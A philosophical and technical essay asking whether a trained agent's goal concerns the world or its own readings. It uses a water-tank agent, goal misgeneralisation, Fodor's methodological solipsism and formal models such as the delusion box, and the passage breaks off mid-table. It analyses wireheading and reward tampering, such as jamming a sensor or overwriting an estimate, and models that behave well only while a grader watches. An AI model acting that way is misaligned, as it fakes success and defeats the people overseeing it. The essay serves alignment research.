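# Whether the difference between goals about the world and goals about representations is well defined for learned agents

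## A trained agent and the things its goal could be about

Most capable AI systems get their behaviour from training. Engineers set up a process that adjusts the system until it performs well, rather than writing the rules by which it picks its actions. A learned agent is a trained system that acts, such as a program that plays chess, steers a robot or works through tasks on a computer. People readily describe these agents by their goals, for example by saying that a robot is trying to reach a door. Such descriptions often predict what the agent will do, but they leave open what the goal is about. The robot detects the door only through a camera, and it has access to the camera's images only through its own processing. Its choices may serve to get it to the door, to get a door-like picture from the camera, or to raise some internal number that normally rises near doors.

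Whether there is a right answer about what a trained agent's goal refers to is partly a question for the philosophy of mind, where philosophers have long asked what makes a thought about one thing and not another. The question also matters in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. A robot whose goal is about its camera image of a door, rather than the door itself, might settle for a photograph of a door taped over its lens.

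An agent's goal, as meant here, is whatever its choices serve to bring about, which may differ from what its designers had in mind. A goal is more than a regularity in behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) separates goals from habits by how goals combine with new knowledge, and cites a classic kind of animal experiment in which researchers move the water in a maze and see whether a rat keeps running to the old spot. If the rat soon stops going there, it was presumably running for the water, but if it carries on, it had a habit.

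### The water tank

A simple invented case is enough to state the problem. A tank on a roof supplies a building, and W is the water level, as a percentage of capacity. A float rides on the water and moves a sensor, which gives a reading S. The agent is a small neural network. From the readings it forms an internal estimate of the level, M, and on the strength of M it opens or closes the inlet valve. The valve changes W, and the loop closes:

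W → float → S → M → valve → W

Once a minute the training program checks the reading. If S is 90 or more, it issues a reward of 1, otherwise 0. The designers want a full tank, but the program has no access to the water, only to the gauge. During training the float works, nobody touches it, and the estimate is accurate, so W, S and M agree at every moment. (A real estimate would start out poor and stay a little noisy. The example leaves that out to keep the puzzle clean.)

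Reward is the number that training uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. The network starts with random weights, the numerical settings that determine its output, and works the valve haphazardly. After each stretch of experience, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make choices that led to more reward more likely. Training produces a set of weights. The rule that computes the reward is part of the training program, and the engineers could delete it once training ends without affecting the agent.

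A reward also needs interpreting. According to Abel and Ho, a reward of 7 means nothing until one connects it to preferences over behaviour. Suppose the training program had instead issued 7 for a full gauge and 4 for anything else. Over runs of a fixed length, the ranking of ways to work the valve would be the same. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximising expected total reward captures all we mean by goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions under which this holds. But the hypothesis is about what a reward can express, and it leaves open what an agent pursues once a reward has trained it.

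An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) illustrates how reward can shape an agent's behaviour without becoming its goal. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. The experimenters then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and collected a large negative reward, even though it could observe its past reward.

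Besides its estimate, the tank agent may have a world model, which predicts what will happen, including the effects of the agent's own actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and distinguishes it from a representation of the current state alone. By that definition, M is not a world model, but "opening the valve for a minute adds two points to the level" would be part of one. Many devices regulate something without any such part. The float valve in a toilet cistern, for example, keeps the cistern full mechanically. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts a thermostat, which holds its temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed, with an agent that keeps succeeding after someone rewires them. That agent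 would need a model of what each mechanism does. In a trained agent, training produces this model too, but does not label its parts.

Some agents have an obvious place to look for a goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, discuss PlaNet, an agent that plans with three learned components. One condenses past observations and actions into a current internal state, one predicts the next state from an action, and one predicts reward from a state. PlaNet generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and refines its plan towards those with the highest predicted reward. The reward predictor is about as close to a written goal as a learned agent gets, but its input is an internal state, a list of numbers that no engineer labelled. Ngo and colleagues count the reward predictor's contents as goals only where it has learned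 robust representations of outcomes in the environment, and they say it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned.

A tank agent built on that plan shows the difficulty. It contains a component whose output is high whenever a certain internal number exceeds 90. An engineer could find the component, copy out every weight, and still not know whether the number represents the water level or the gauge reading.

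### Three candidate goals

The tank agent's goal could be high W, high S or high M: a full tank, a full reading or a full estimate. To compare them, take a policy π, meaning a complete rule for choosing actions, and count the minutes it can expect to score as successes under each goal. For high W the count is

$$J_W(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_t [\,W_t\ge 90\,]$$

where the bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it fails. $J_S$ and $J_M$ are the same with S and M in place of W. In training the three quantities agree whatever the agent does with the valve, so $J_W=J_S=J_M$ for every policy. The goals therefore share a best policy, and they also agree on every comparison between worse ones. $J_S$ happens to be the expected total reward as well. An agent with any of the three goals earns the same reward, and the learning algorithm has nothing by which to prefer one of them.

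The phrase "whatever the agent does with the valve" matters there. If the agent had an arm that could lift the float, the two goals would differ even in training, because lifting the float would make S high without raising W. But if the agent never happened to try the arm, the training data would not distinguish the goals.

Some vocabulary helps to keep the candidates apart.

- **Distal** means far along the causal chain from the agent's internal states, as the water level is.
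- **Proximal** means near the agent on that chain, as a sensor reading or a stored estimate is.
- A **world-directed goal** has a distal state as its success condition. High W is one.
- A **representation-directed goal** has a proximal state as its success condition: a reading, a reward record or an internal estimate. High S and high M both qualify.
- A **vehicle** is the physical or computational state that does the representing, here a pattern of activity in the network.
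- **Content** is what a vehicle represents, here (presumably) that the tank is so many per cent full.
- **Wireheading** is securing a high measurement or reward while leaving undone what it was meant to measure.

Wedging a brick under the float would be wireheading. AISafety.info explains that the word comes from experiments on rats with electrodes in their brains. Some of the rats kept pressing a button that stimulated their pleasure centres until they died of hunger or thirst. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical case closer to the tank, in which a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

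The vehicle and its content are easy to confuse in the case of high M, because "the estimate is high" can describe either the number in memory or what that number represents. On the second reading, the goal is the same as high W. As a separate candidate, high M is the goal of having the number itself be high, whether or not there is any water.

Experiments have produced real agents whose training left the goal open in a similar way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a coin worth 10 points of reward always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, dodging obstacles as competently as before. Both "go right" and "go to the tall wall at the end" fitted the agents' training as well as "get the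 coin" did, and the experimenters needed further tests before they could favour "go right" over the wall. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where the learned goal looks correct in training and proves wrong afterwards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats an agent's tampering with its own reward as a form of goal misgeneralisation.

The tank is a harder case than CoinRun for two reasons. First, the coin and the wall are separate objects in the game, so an experimenter can move one without the other, whereas W, S and M lie on a single causal chain and W reaches the agent only through S and M. Second, the reward follows a different kind of thing. Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, which was possible because the reward followed the coin. In the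 tank the reward follows the gauge, so training with faulty floats would separate high S from high W but would reward high S. To favour high W, the designers would have to base the reward on another measurement, such as a dipstick reading, and the same question would arise about the dipstick.

Ngo and colleagues suggest as a heuristic that, other things equal, an agent is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. These include goals about the feedback mechanism, such as maximising the reward that a supervisor records, because they correlate with reward under any reward function. In the tank example, all three candidate goals correlate perfectly with reward, so the heuristic doesn't favour any of them. The learning algorithm's tendency to favour goals that are simpler for the network to represent could still make a difference, but there are arguments both ways.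 A goal about S could be simpler because S is already an input, but a network that has to predict how the level will change may need to represent something like W anyway.

The same problem arises outside toy examples. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study language models that may adapt their behaviour to whatever they believe is rewarded by their grader (the system that scores their output). They observe that such a model and an aligned one "can look identical while a grader is watching".

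### What the agent wants, believes and can do

Suppose that after training the float jams at 95. The tank drains, the agent leaves the valve shut, and the taps run dry. This behavior alone doesn't show that the agent never cared about water.

The taps could have run dry for any of three reasons. The agent's goal may have been high S all along, in which case the agent has achieved it. The goal may instead have been high W, and the agent has a false belief about W, as a human caretaker with only that gauge would. If the agent also receives data from a flow meter, which has recorded heavy use all morning and no inflow, then it had evidence that the tank was emptying. In that case, an agent with the goal of high W may have lacked the competence to draw that conclusion from the data.

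An agent's behaviour can change with its beliefs while its goal stays fixed, and ordinary observation, however extensive, may not reveal which beliefs it has. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines an AI's belief as a probabilistic statement that follows from its internal model, and calls the AI grounded in a setting when its model is right about the effects of every available decision there. The paper's example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments to maximise an average outcome score. Two internal models agree on everything observable in training, including the effects of both treatments. But if the patients are given a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, the treatments average 0.2 and 0.8 under one model, and 0.8 and 0.4 under the other. The system would therefore choose opposite treatments depending on which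 model it had learned, even though its goal and its flawless performance in training would be the same in both cases. Similarly, in the tank example, an agent's response to a jammed float is evidence about its goal only when combined with some account of what it believes about floats.

Competence also needs its own measure. Richens and colleagues use a failure rate δ, defined so that the agent's chance of achieving a goal is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. At δ = 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as that policy would. This measures performance on a stated goal, without assuming that the agent is rational or has that goal in any deeper sense. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate to a goal square on grids from 7 by 7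 to 15 by 15. The share of optimal moves fell steadily as the grids became larger and more cluttered, but it would be odd to infer that the model's goal was weaker on the larger grids. They warn that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than a missing goal, and note that there is no established method for attributing goals reliably.

Making an agent more competent does not correct a wrong goal, either. Ngo and colleagues point out that if a planning agent's reward predictor is systematically wrong, a better predictor of consequences can make things worse, because the agent gets better at planning towards the wrong outcome. For example, if the tank agent's goal is high S, a more capable version is more likely to think of the brick.

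Goal, belief and competence thus have to be distinguished before anyone can say much about any of them. This is awkward for the tank agent because M is both its belief about the water and a candidate for its goal. A plan that corrupts M is a bad plan if the goal is high W, since M then serves as evidence, but a shortcut if the goal is high M.

Suppose that the agent's beliefs are known, its competence is high, and the training record is complete. The record still fits high W, high S and high M equally well, and it is unclear whether there is a fact about which of the three is the agent's goal. Some would say that the goal could only be high M, since an agent can act only on its internal states. Others would experiment with the float to find out. Both groups assume that there is such a fact.

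## The argument that every goal is about internal states

The view that the tank agent's goal could only be high M comes from an argument that has nothing to do with tanks. If it works, it works for every agent, however competent and however trained. Nobody would need to experiment with the float, because a goal about the water was never possible. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

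1. Only internal states directly cause an agent's choices. Nothing outside affects a choice without first affecting something inside.
2. The agent's evaluation of its options is a function of its internal states.
3. Two worlds that leave the agent in the same internal state get the same choice from it.
4. Therefore the agent's goals are about its internal states.

Let h(w) be the agent's complete internal state in world w, and let f be the rule that turns internal states into choices. The agent's choice in w is f(h(w)), so whenever h(w₁) = h(w₂), the choices match. Suppose the agent's only instrument is the float. In w₁ the tank is full and the float works. In w₂ the tank is empty, and the float jammed at "full" before anyone switched the agent on. The agent does the same thing in both worlds. On this argument, it is then hard to see what could give the agent the goal of being in w₁ rather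 than w₂.

### A paperclip maximiser in the Game of Life

A blunt version of the argument appears in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The opening post asks for arguments for or against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that intelligence and motivation are essentially unrelated, so that a superintelligence could have nearly any goal. One commenter, cousin_it, describes a machine that mechanically picks, from every available action, the one that leads to the most paperclips. Another, Dmytry, objects that such a machine would have senses but nothing that counts real paperclips. It might put one paperclip in a box of mirrors and count infinitely many, or edit its own code to the same effect. Practical AI systems, according to Dmytry, "have the goals defined on the internal representations". On this view, such wireheading is a perfectly valid solution,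 which designers have to block with constraints.

In reply, cousin_it describes a paperclip maximiser that runs in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Some patterns in the grid work as computers, and small patterns called gliders travel across it. The maximiser is a program with a formal description of its universe, including a copy of itself. It searches for an output that it can prove will lead to many paperclips (here, copies of some simple pattern), writes that output to a register connected to machinery that acts on the grid, and halts.

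A test inside a machine can come out true because the condition holds, or because something has altered the test or its inputs. Dmytry asks why the program would make the condition hold when it could instead fire a glider into its own computer and flip the cells that define the goal.

In reply, cousin_it compares the program to one that searches for a whole number N satisfying an equation. Suppose that outputting a certain number would launch a glider that rewrites the equation so that this number becomes a solution. The program skips the number anyway, because it doesn't solve the equation that the program is checking. Dmytry fairly complains that cousin_it never wrote the equation down. The glider is a solution if the equation is about the contents of certain cells in the computer, but not if it is about patterns elsewhere on the grid. But a programmer could write either equation, which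 counts against the claim that every goal must be of the first kind.

Another commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, makes the point without equations. An agent's map of the world can represent an event and, separately, the agent's own representation of that event, so a goal can refer to one and not the other. Dmytry asks in reply whether the agent can distinguish two events that produce the same state of the map. It can't, whatever its goal is. But that limits what the agent can detect, while Nesov's claim is about what its goal can specify.

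The thread doesn't settle what would happen with a learned agent. Another commenter, Eugine_Nier, notes that the Game of Life program starts with a completely accurate model of its world and takes no input from its surroundings. Replying to the point about input, cousin_it concedes that nobody yet understands exactly how an AI should sense and modify itself. Dmytry concedes that such a program is possible, but doubts that anything like it would arise unless somebody hand-coded much of what the AI ought to learn. A single hand-written counterexample is enough to refute the four-step argument, which was about which goals are possible, but by the end of the thread the dispute is about which goals are likely.

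*Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*, another forum post, describes a planning agent that searches its world model for plans with high predicted reward. The search would optimise the world itself if the model were a perfect simulation, but with an imperfect model, a deep search may find a plan that works only in the model. The post gives the example of a game between two strong chess engines, which sometimes both estimate that they are slightly ahead. Each engine steers towards positions that it rates highly, so play tends to reach the positions on which their estimates disagree most. The post adds that an agent might keep choosing plans by its model's predicted rewards even if the model contains the knowledge of how it differs from reality.

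The post shares Dmytry's premise that the goal is inside the agent, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about wireheading. Suppose the agent predicts that seizing its reward signal would reinforce everything in it indiscriminately until its present goals were gone. It evaluates that future with its present goals, so it may reject the plan as a blunder. Since the same premise can lead one writer to expect wireheading and another to expect a refusal, it evidently does little to settle which to expect.

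The contrast in the post's title is doubtful too. *Optimization*, a wiki entry that Eliezer Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, describes an agent as choosing by how it orders predicted outcomes, and an optimisation process as moving the world into otherwise improbable states. The ordering happens inside the agent, while the process changes the world outside it. *The ground of optimization* goes further and does not separate an optimising engine from the thing it optimises. It defines an optimising system as a physical process in which part of the universe moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from many starting points and despite disturbances. By that definition, the agent, valve, tank and float form one system, and while the float works, a full tank is one of the things that system moves towards.

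### Fodor's methodological solipsism

A similar but older and more careful argument appears in the philosophy of mind. In *Methodological solipsism considered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology* (1980), Jerry Fodor asked what follows if thinking is computation. John Haugeland reprinted the paper in *Mind Design*, a collection on philosophy, psychology and AI.

A computer operates on symbols by their form, roughly their shape, regardless of whether they are true or what they refer to. Fodor's formality condition is the corresponding claim about minds. It says that mental processes have access only to the formal properties of mental representations, and not to semantic ones such as truth, reference and meaning. He imagines a computer whose senses write on its tape. The same symbols on the tape produce the same computation whether the senses report the surroundings accurately or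 a demon types the reports to deceive the machine.

Fodor's example is a program by Terry Winograd that answered questions about toy blocks and planned how to rearrange them. The blocks did not exist, but Winograd had set up the machine's memory to contain the data it would have had if they did. Fodor called it "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". He calls this way of doing psychology methodological solipsism, a name he credits to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. It means explaining behaviour by mental states individuated without reference to anything outside the thinker.

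Part of his case is a comparison of two rules, which carry over easily to the tank:

- (a) If the level is below 90, open the valve.
- (b) If you believe that the level is below 90, open the valve.

Suppose the tank is empty, the float has jammed at "full", and a human caretaker leaves the valve shut. The caretaker has broken rule (a) but complied with rule (b). Even so, the caretaker would do the same things in trying to follow either rule. Once they have done everything possible to find out the level, they can only act on what they believe it to be. Fodor compares a rule that demands more than this to the advice "buy low, sell high".

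This is probably about the best defence the first three steps will get, but Fodor does not take the fourth. He writes that representations can have semantic properties even if mental operations have no access to them. When he thinks about the baseball pitcher Robin Roberts, his thought is about Roberts, presumably because of some facts about how the two of them are causally situated in the world. Identifying those facts is a separate task from explaining how the thought operates in his head.

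Putnam's best-known example, which Fodor discusses at length, separates the two questions. Exact duplicates of us, down to the microparticles, live on a distant planet where the stuff they call "water" is not H₂O but another substance, XYZ. Putnam concludes that we think about water and they do not, although everything in our heads is the same. Fodor allows that one might reasonably reply that XYZ is just another kind of water. A version with the tank avoids the chemistry. If an exact copy of the agent is installed on the roof next door and both tanks are at 60%, the two agents are in the same internal state, but one has an estimate of the first tank and the other of the second. If this description is right, an internal state alone does not determine what it is about, and a fact about internal states cannot by itself establish step 4.

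Fodor was gloomy about ever having a science of this second subject. A law connecting thoughts to their objects would need a proper scientific description of the objects, and for that psychologists would have to wait until the other sciences had finished. His conclusion is therefore about research strategy, and it is compatible with thoughts being about the world all along. (For a water tank the wait should be short, since the engineers who installed the float know how it works.)

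### Which steps hold

Premise 1 is true of the last link in the causal chain, because something in the network moves the valve and the water can affect the valve only through the network. But the water is still a cause. In W → float → S → M → valve, a drop in the water level opens the valve by way of M, in the same sense that a driver turns a car by way of the steering wheel. If W didn't count as a cause because M comes later, most of M's own inner workings wouldn't count either, since they come before the final signal to the valve.

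That raises the question of where the agent's inside begins. Another commentator on Fodor's paper asked how much of a person's body lies within the boundary when psychologists speak of internal states, and noticed a temptation to keep moving the boundary inward until only neurons remain. With the tank agent, an engineer could count the sensor as part of the agent, which makes S an internal state. Or the engineer could count only the component that compares plans, which makes M an external input. If it is a fact about the agent that its goal is about internal states, that should not depend on where the engineer draws the boundary.

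Premise 2 is also true, but it establishes less than it seems to. In *States' rights*, a commentary on the same paper, Block and Bromberger point out that what a representation causes depends on the state it belongs to. Believing that Marvin is melancholy has different consequences from hoping that he is. The same is true of numbers in a network. In the tank agent, 95 could be the present estimate in one part, a prediction for tomorrow in another, and the level at which a plan counts as a success in a third. Fodor accepted the correction and replied that, strictly speaking, mental operations apply to states, in virtue of the form of the representations in them. We can therefore know that an evaluation is a function of internal states without knowing which of many functions it is or which of many states it depends on.

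Block and Bromberger also warn Fodor against counting every internal difference that affects behaviour as a difference in form, since his thesis would then be nearly trivial. The argument about goals runs a similar risk. If "internal state" covers everything in the agent that bears on its choice, the first two premises are true of any physical device, including the float valve in a toilet cistern. The premises would then be hard to dispute, but we could hardly use them to decide between three rival goals.

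Premise 3 follows from premise 1, at least for an agent that doesn't choose at random. (For one that does, each choice has the same probability in both worlds.) But premise 3 is about the agent's complete internal state, not just the number M. Two agents with M at 95 may choose differently if one of them remembers jamming the float.

That leaves step 4, which does not follow because it confuses the vehicle, the state that does the representing, with the content, what that state represents. A driver planning a route may look only at a paper map, but the route runs along roads. Likewise, the tank agent computes its evaluation from a number in memory, and that number may be a prediction of the water level. If it is, the evaluation is also a function of the predicted level. An evaluation can therefore be computed from an internal state and still be about an external one.

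### What else the argument would prove

One sign that the last step is faulty is that the same reasoning would make every belief a belief about the believer's brain or memory. Only internal states directly cause an agent to form a belief, and two worlds that leave the agent in the same state produce the same belief.

Applied to beliefs, the argument would turn the tank agent's estimate that the tank is 95% full into an estimate that a number in its memory is 95. The agent could then hardly be wrong, because when the float jams and the tank drains, the number in memory is still 95. We could no longer say that the agent leaves the valve shut because it is mistaken about the water, although that is the natural explanation. By the same reasoning, the belief of the argument's supporters that all agents have goals about internal states would be a belief about their own brains, which isn't what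 they meant to assert.

Dmytry comes close to accepting this argument for people. In an example from the LessWrong thread, someone you love falls ill and you could upload their mind into an indistinguishable robot body. Some people would count this as a rescue, while others would think the person had died and been replaced by a robot. Dmytry infers that everyone is only trying to solve the problem on their own map. But people who regard the upload as a death wouldn't ordinarily be satisfied by a drug that made them believe otherwise. The two groups disagree about what counts as survival, but both could still have the person's survival as their goal.

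The argument also has a problem with goals about the future, as goals usually are. When an agent chooses, it has no direct access to its later internal states and can only predict them, as it does the water level. If lack of direct access rules out a goal about tomorrow's water level, it also rules out a goal about tomorrow's estimate of that level. The goal could then only be about the agent's present state, which no plan can change. So the argument, which was meant to favour high M over high W, excludes both.

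### Three plans for an empty tank

The difference between vehicle and content affects what the agent does, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the tank is empty and the agent knows it. Success is worth 10, and the agent can choose among three plans. It can fill the tank, which subtracts 3, or it can jam the float at "full" or overwrite its own estimate with "full", each of which subtracts 1.

The agent's world model predicts the level, the reading and the estimate that would result from each plan. Write Ŵ, Ŝ and M̂ for these predictions, to distinguish them from the actual W, S and M. Scored by predicted level, a plan is worth

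$$10\,[\hat{W}\ge 90]-\text{cost}$$

with the bracket read as before. The other two scorings put Ŝ or M̂ in place of Ŵ.

| Plan | Predicted level, reading, estimate | Score by level | Score by reading | Score by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the tank (cost 3) | 100, 100, 100 | **7** | 7 | 7 |
| Jam the float (cost 1) | 0, 100, 0 | −1 | **9** | −1 |
| Overwrite the estimate (cost 1) | 0, 0, 100 | −1 | −1 | **9** |

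The estimate normally follows the reading, but the second row has a zero for the estimate because the agent remembers jamming the float and predicts that it will discount the reading. To get a high estimate, it has to tamper with the estimate itself.

All three scorings use the same world model and the same nine predictions, run entirely inside the agent, and satisfy all three premises. But scoring by level leads the agent to fill the tank, scoring by reading leads it to jam the float, and scoring by estimate leads it to overwrite its memory. The evaluation runs in the same place in every case, so its location can't explain why the choices differ.

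We can also use the table to answer Dmytry's glider. Add a fourth plan, in which the agent rewrites its scoring code to return 10 whatever happens, and suppose that doing so subtracts 1 from the plan's score. The predicted level, reading and estimate all stay at 0, so the plan scores −1 in every column. The new code would return 10, but the agent chooses a plan before the rewrite, using the old code. The plan would score 9 only for an agent that scored plans by the predicted output of its own future scoring code. That goal is possible, though fairly peculiar, and the premises don't imply that every agent must have it.

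A defender of the argument could accept all of this and still say that the first agent's goal is about its internal water-number, the second's about its internal gauge-number, and the third's about its internal estimate-number. All three goals would then be about internal states, but the agents would still make three different choices. To predict which agent will jam the float, the defender would have to distinguish the water-number from the gauge-number, which is the original distinction under new names.

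### The part of the argument that survives

An agent cannot respond to a difference that never reaches its internal states, even if its goal is about the world. In the two worlds described at the start, a full tank with a working float and an empty tank with a jammed float leave the agent in the same state. An agent that scores outcomes by the tank's level and one that scores them by the reading may both leave the valve shut in both worlds.

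The qualification "never" is important because an agent can sometimes get the information. Suppose that the gauge reads "full", but the agent gives even odds that the float has jammed over an empty tank. Checking with a dipstick lowers the score by 1, and filling still lowers it by 3. An agent scored by the tank's level can expect 5 on average if it does nothing and 7 if it runs the filling routine regardless. If it checks first and fills only an empty tank, it can expect 10 − 1 − 1.5 = 7.5, so it checks. An agent scored by the gauge's reading gets 10 if it does nothing and at most 9 if it checks. Both agents have the same evidence and the same uncertainty, but only the one scored by level has a reason to check whether the tank is empty.

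A more serious gap in the reply is that the table came with labels for the level, the reading and the estimate, while a trained network has no such labels. Eugene Charniak, a computer scientist who also commented on Fodor's paper, imagined a machine that recognises objects through a television camera while a device feeds it false signals. He argued that a theory of how thoughts connect to the world could predict nothing that a purely formal theory had not already predicted. By the same argument, an engineer who knew every weight and every input of the tank agent could predict each movement of the valve without mentioning water.

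The engineer's formal description would still show a difference between the three agents, since their scoring code reads different numbers, but it would not show why one of those numbers counts as the predicted water level. The engineer may add that label only for convenience, or it may reflect a real connection between the number and the tank. The obvious candidate for that connection is tracking, which means that the number continues to match the level when circumstances change. Either way, explaining the label requires more than saying where the evaluation runs.

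A learned agent may not have separate numbers for the level, the reading and the estimate. Because the three always agreed in training, a network could have done well with a single quantity standing in for all of them. In that agent, the three scorings would be the same code, and nothing in the code would determine which of them it was running. The argument from internal states is wrong that this must be true of every agent, but it could well be true of some.

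## How formal models of agents draw the line

Whoever writes a mathematical model of an agent must state what the agent's goal takes as its input, so the model's terms have stated meanings, unlike the numbers inside a trained network. Researchers have used such models to work out which goals would lead an agent to deceive its own sensors.

In the usual model, the agent takes an action and receives an observation at each time step, and its history is the sequence of both so far. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The agent also has a prior, a probability distribution over the ways the world might work, and it picks the actions with the highest expected utility given its prior and its history. For the tank agent, the actions are valve settings and the observations are gauge readings. The water level is part of the state of the world, which the agent never observes directly.

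A designer could define the tank agent's utility on the latest reading, so that the agent gets 1 whenever S is at least 90. The utility could instead depend on the whole history, so that a reading of 95 might earn 0 if the agent had jammed the float an hour earlier. Or the designer could define it on the state that the world model infers from the history. The agent would then get the probability that the tank is full, which is 1 when it is certain that the tank is full.

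### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied agents that can rewrite their own observations. They start from AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those that a shorter program can generate. Between the world and the agent they add a "delusion box", which runs a program on each observation before the agent receives it. The agent supplies that program as part of its action. The box passes observations through unaltered until the agent changes the program.

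Take first an agent whose utility is its latest reward, a number from 0 to 1. Let P be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P, since the box can report a reward of 1 for ever. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore the better choice once

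$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work at the valve earns 0.5 on average, the agent uses the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that it has one. That threshold rises to about 91% if honest work earns 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to reach the certainty it needs.

Their goal-seeking agent has a utility that depends on every observation so far and equals 1 when the observations meet the goal. It uses the box too, because the box can produce the shortest string of observations that meets the goal, usually sooner than the agent could meet it by acting on the world. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores by guessing its next observation, programs the box to output something easy to guess. Both agents have to replace their real observations to do this, whereas the reward-maximising agent can falsify its reward and go on observing everything else. Only a knowledge-seeking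 agent, which scores by ruling out hypotheses about its environment, has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world beyond the box from the output of a program it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs. They assume that the world behind the box has no access to the program inside the box, and they don't require the agent to be computable. They conclude that every agent they studied except the knowledge-seeker is interested only in "some inner value" and not in the environment as such. This conclusion is fair for those agents, but none of them had a utility function defined on the state of the world behind the box.

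### Utility over a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) starts with the example of his dogs, who are out of sight as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on his model of the house rather than on anything he can see or hear.

His agent works in two steps. First it finds the program q that best explains its history, trading off how well the program fits against how long it is. The program has internal states z that the agent doesn't observe, such as a variable for the water level. The agent then computes its utility as an average over the internal states that the history leaves open:

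$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

If $u_q$ is 1 when the tank is full and 0 otherwise, u(h) is the probability that the tank is full, given everything the agent has observed and done.

In Hibbard's first example, the world consists of three true-or-false variables that follow a fixed rule, except that one of them has a 1% chance at each step of taking the opposite value. The agent observes only two of the variables and scores 1 whenever one of its own actions matches the third. It can also overwrite its observations with any values, but Hibbard proves that it won't. The agent has to infer the third variable from the other two, and its model predicts that if it cut off the real observations, its estimates would get worse as the random changes built up.

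In the second example, the agent must guess the next value of a single variable it can observe. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that keeps watching guesses right 87.5% of the time, because it is certain on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth. An agent that feeds itself false observations is right half the time.

Hibbard acknowledges that these are two examples, not a general proof. The agent in them is also unusual because its actions don't affect the variables it cares about. It only guesses, so the examples don't compare the value of observing the world with the value of changing it. He adds that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would need no further observations, and its utility function would give it no reason to protect them.

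Hibbard explains that his result doesn't contradict the delusion-box arguments because those concern utilities defined from observations alone, while his depends on actions as well. That description fits the reward-maximising and goal-seeking agents, but it fits the prediction-seeker less clearly, because its score depends on what it predicted from its whole history, including its actions. A utility function can therefore take in the agent's actions and still favour the box, depending on how it uses them.

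### Every goal about the world is also a goal about histories

Hibbard's formula has hidden states of the world on the right side and only a history on the left. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a utility defined on a learned model has to be a function of the entire history, because the agent infers the model from all of it. More generally, any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about histories, and the proof doesn't require the agent to settle on one best program.

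Let s be everything that happens in the world during a run, h the complete history at the end of it, and u(s) a utility that depends only on the world. A policy π picks each action from the history so far. The probability that π leads to both s and h is then a product of two factors:

$$P_\pi(s,h)=\pi(h)\,Q(s,h)$$

Here π(h) is the probability that the policy picks the actions in h, given the observations in h. Q(s, h) is the probability, according to the agent's prior, that the world responds to those actions as s and h describe. Once we know h, the probability of s is

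$$P(s\mid h)=\frac{\pi(h)\,Q(s,h)}{\sum_{s'}\pi(h)\,Q(s',h)}=\frac{Q(s,h)}{\sum_{s'}Q(s',h)}$$

The policy has cancelled out. What a history indicates about the world is the same whichever policy produced it, so we can define a single function of histories, the expected value of u given h:

$$U(h)=\sum_s P(s\mid h)\,u(s)$$

Now take the expected value of U under any policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U(h)]=\sum_h P_\pi(h)\sum_s P(s\mid h)\,u(s)=\sum_{s,h}P_\pi(s,h)\,u(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(s)]$$

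By the law of total expectation, averaging the conditional averages gives the overall average. U and u therefore assign every policy the same value and rank all policies alike. Everitt and Hutter (2018) use the same step, which they call a type cast, in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* to compare a designer's utility over states of the world with an agent's utility over histories.

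Suppose the tank agent acts once and then gets one reading. The tank has a 20% chance of starting full and an 80% chance of starting empty. Opening the valve fills an empty tank nine times out of ten and leaves a full tank full. Jamming the float makes the gauge read "full" without changing the water level. The float is accurate unless the agent jams it.

| History | Probability, given the action | U: probability that the tank is full | Score by reading |
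|---|---|---|---|
| Fill, then "full" | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Fill, then "empty" | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Jam, then "full" | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

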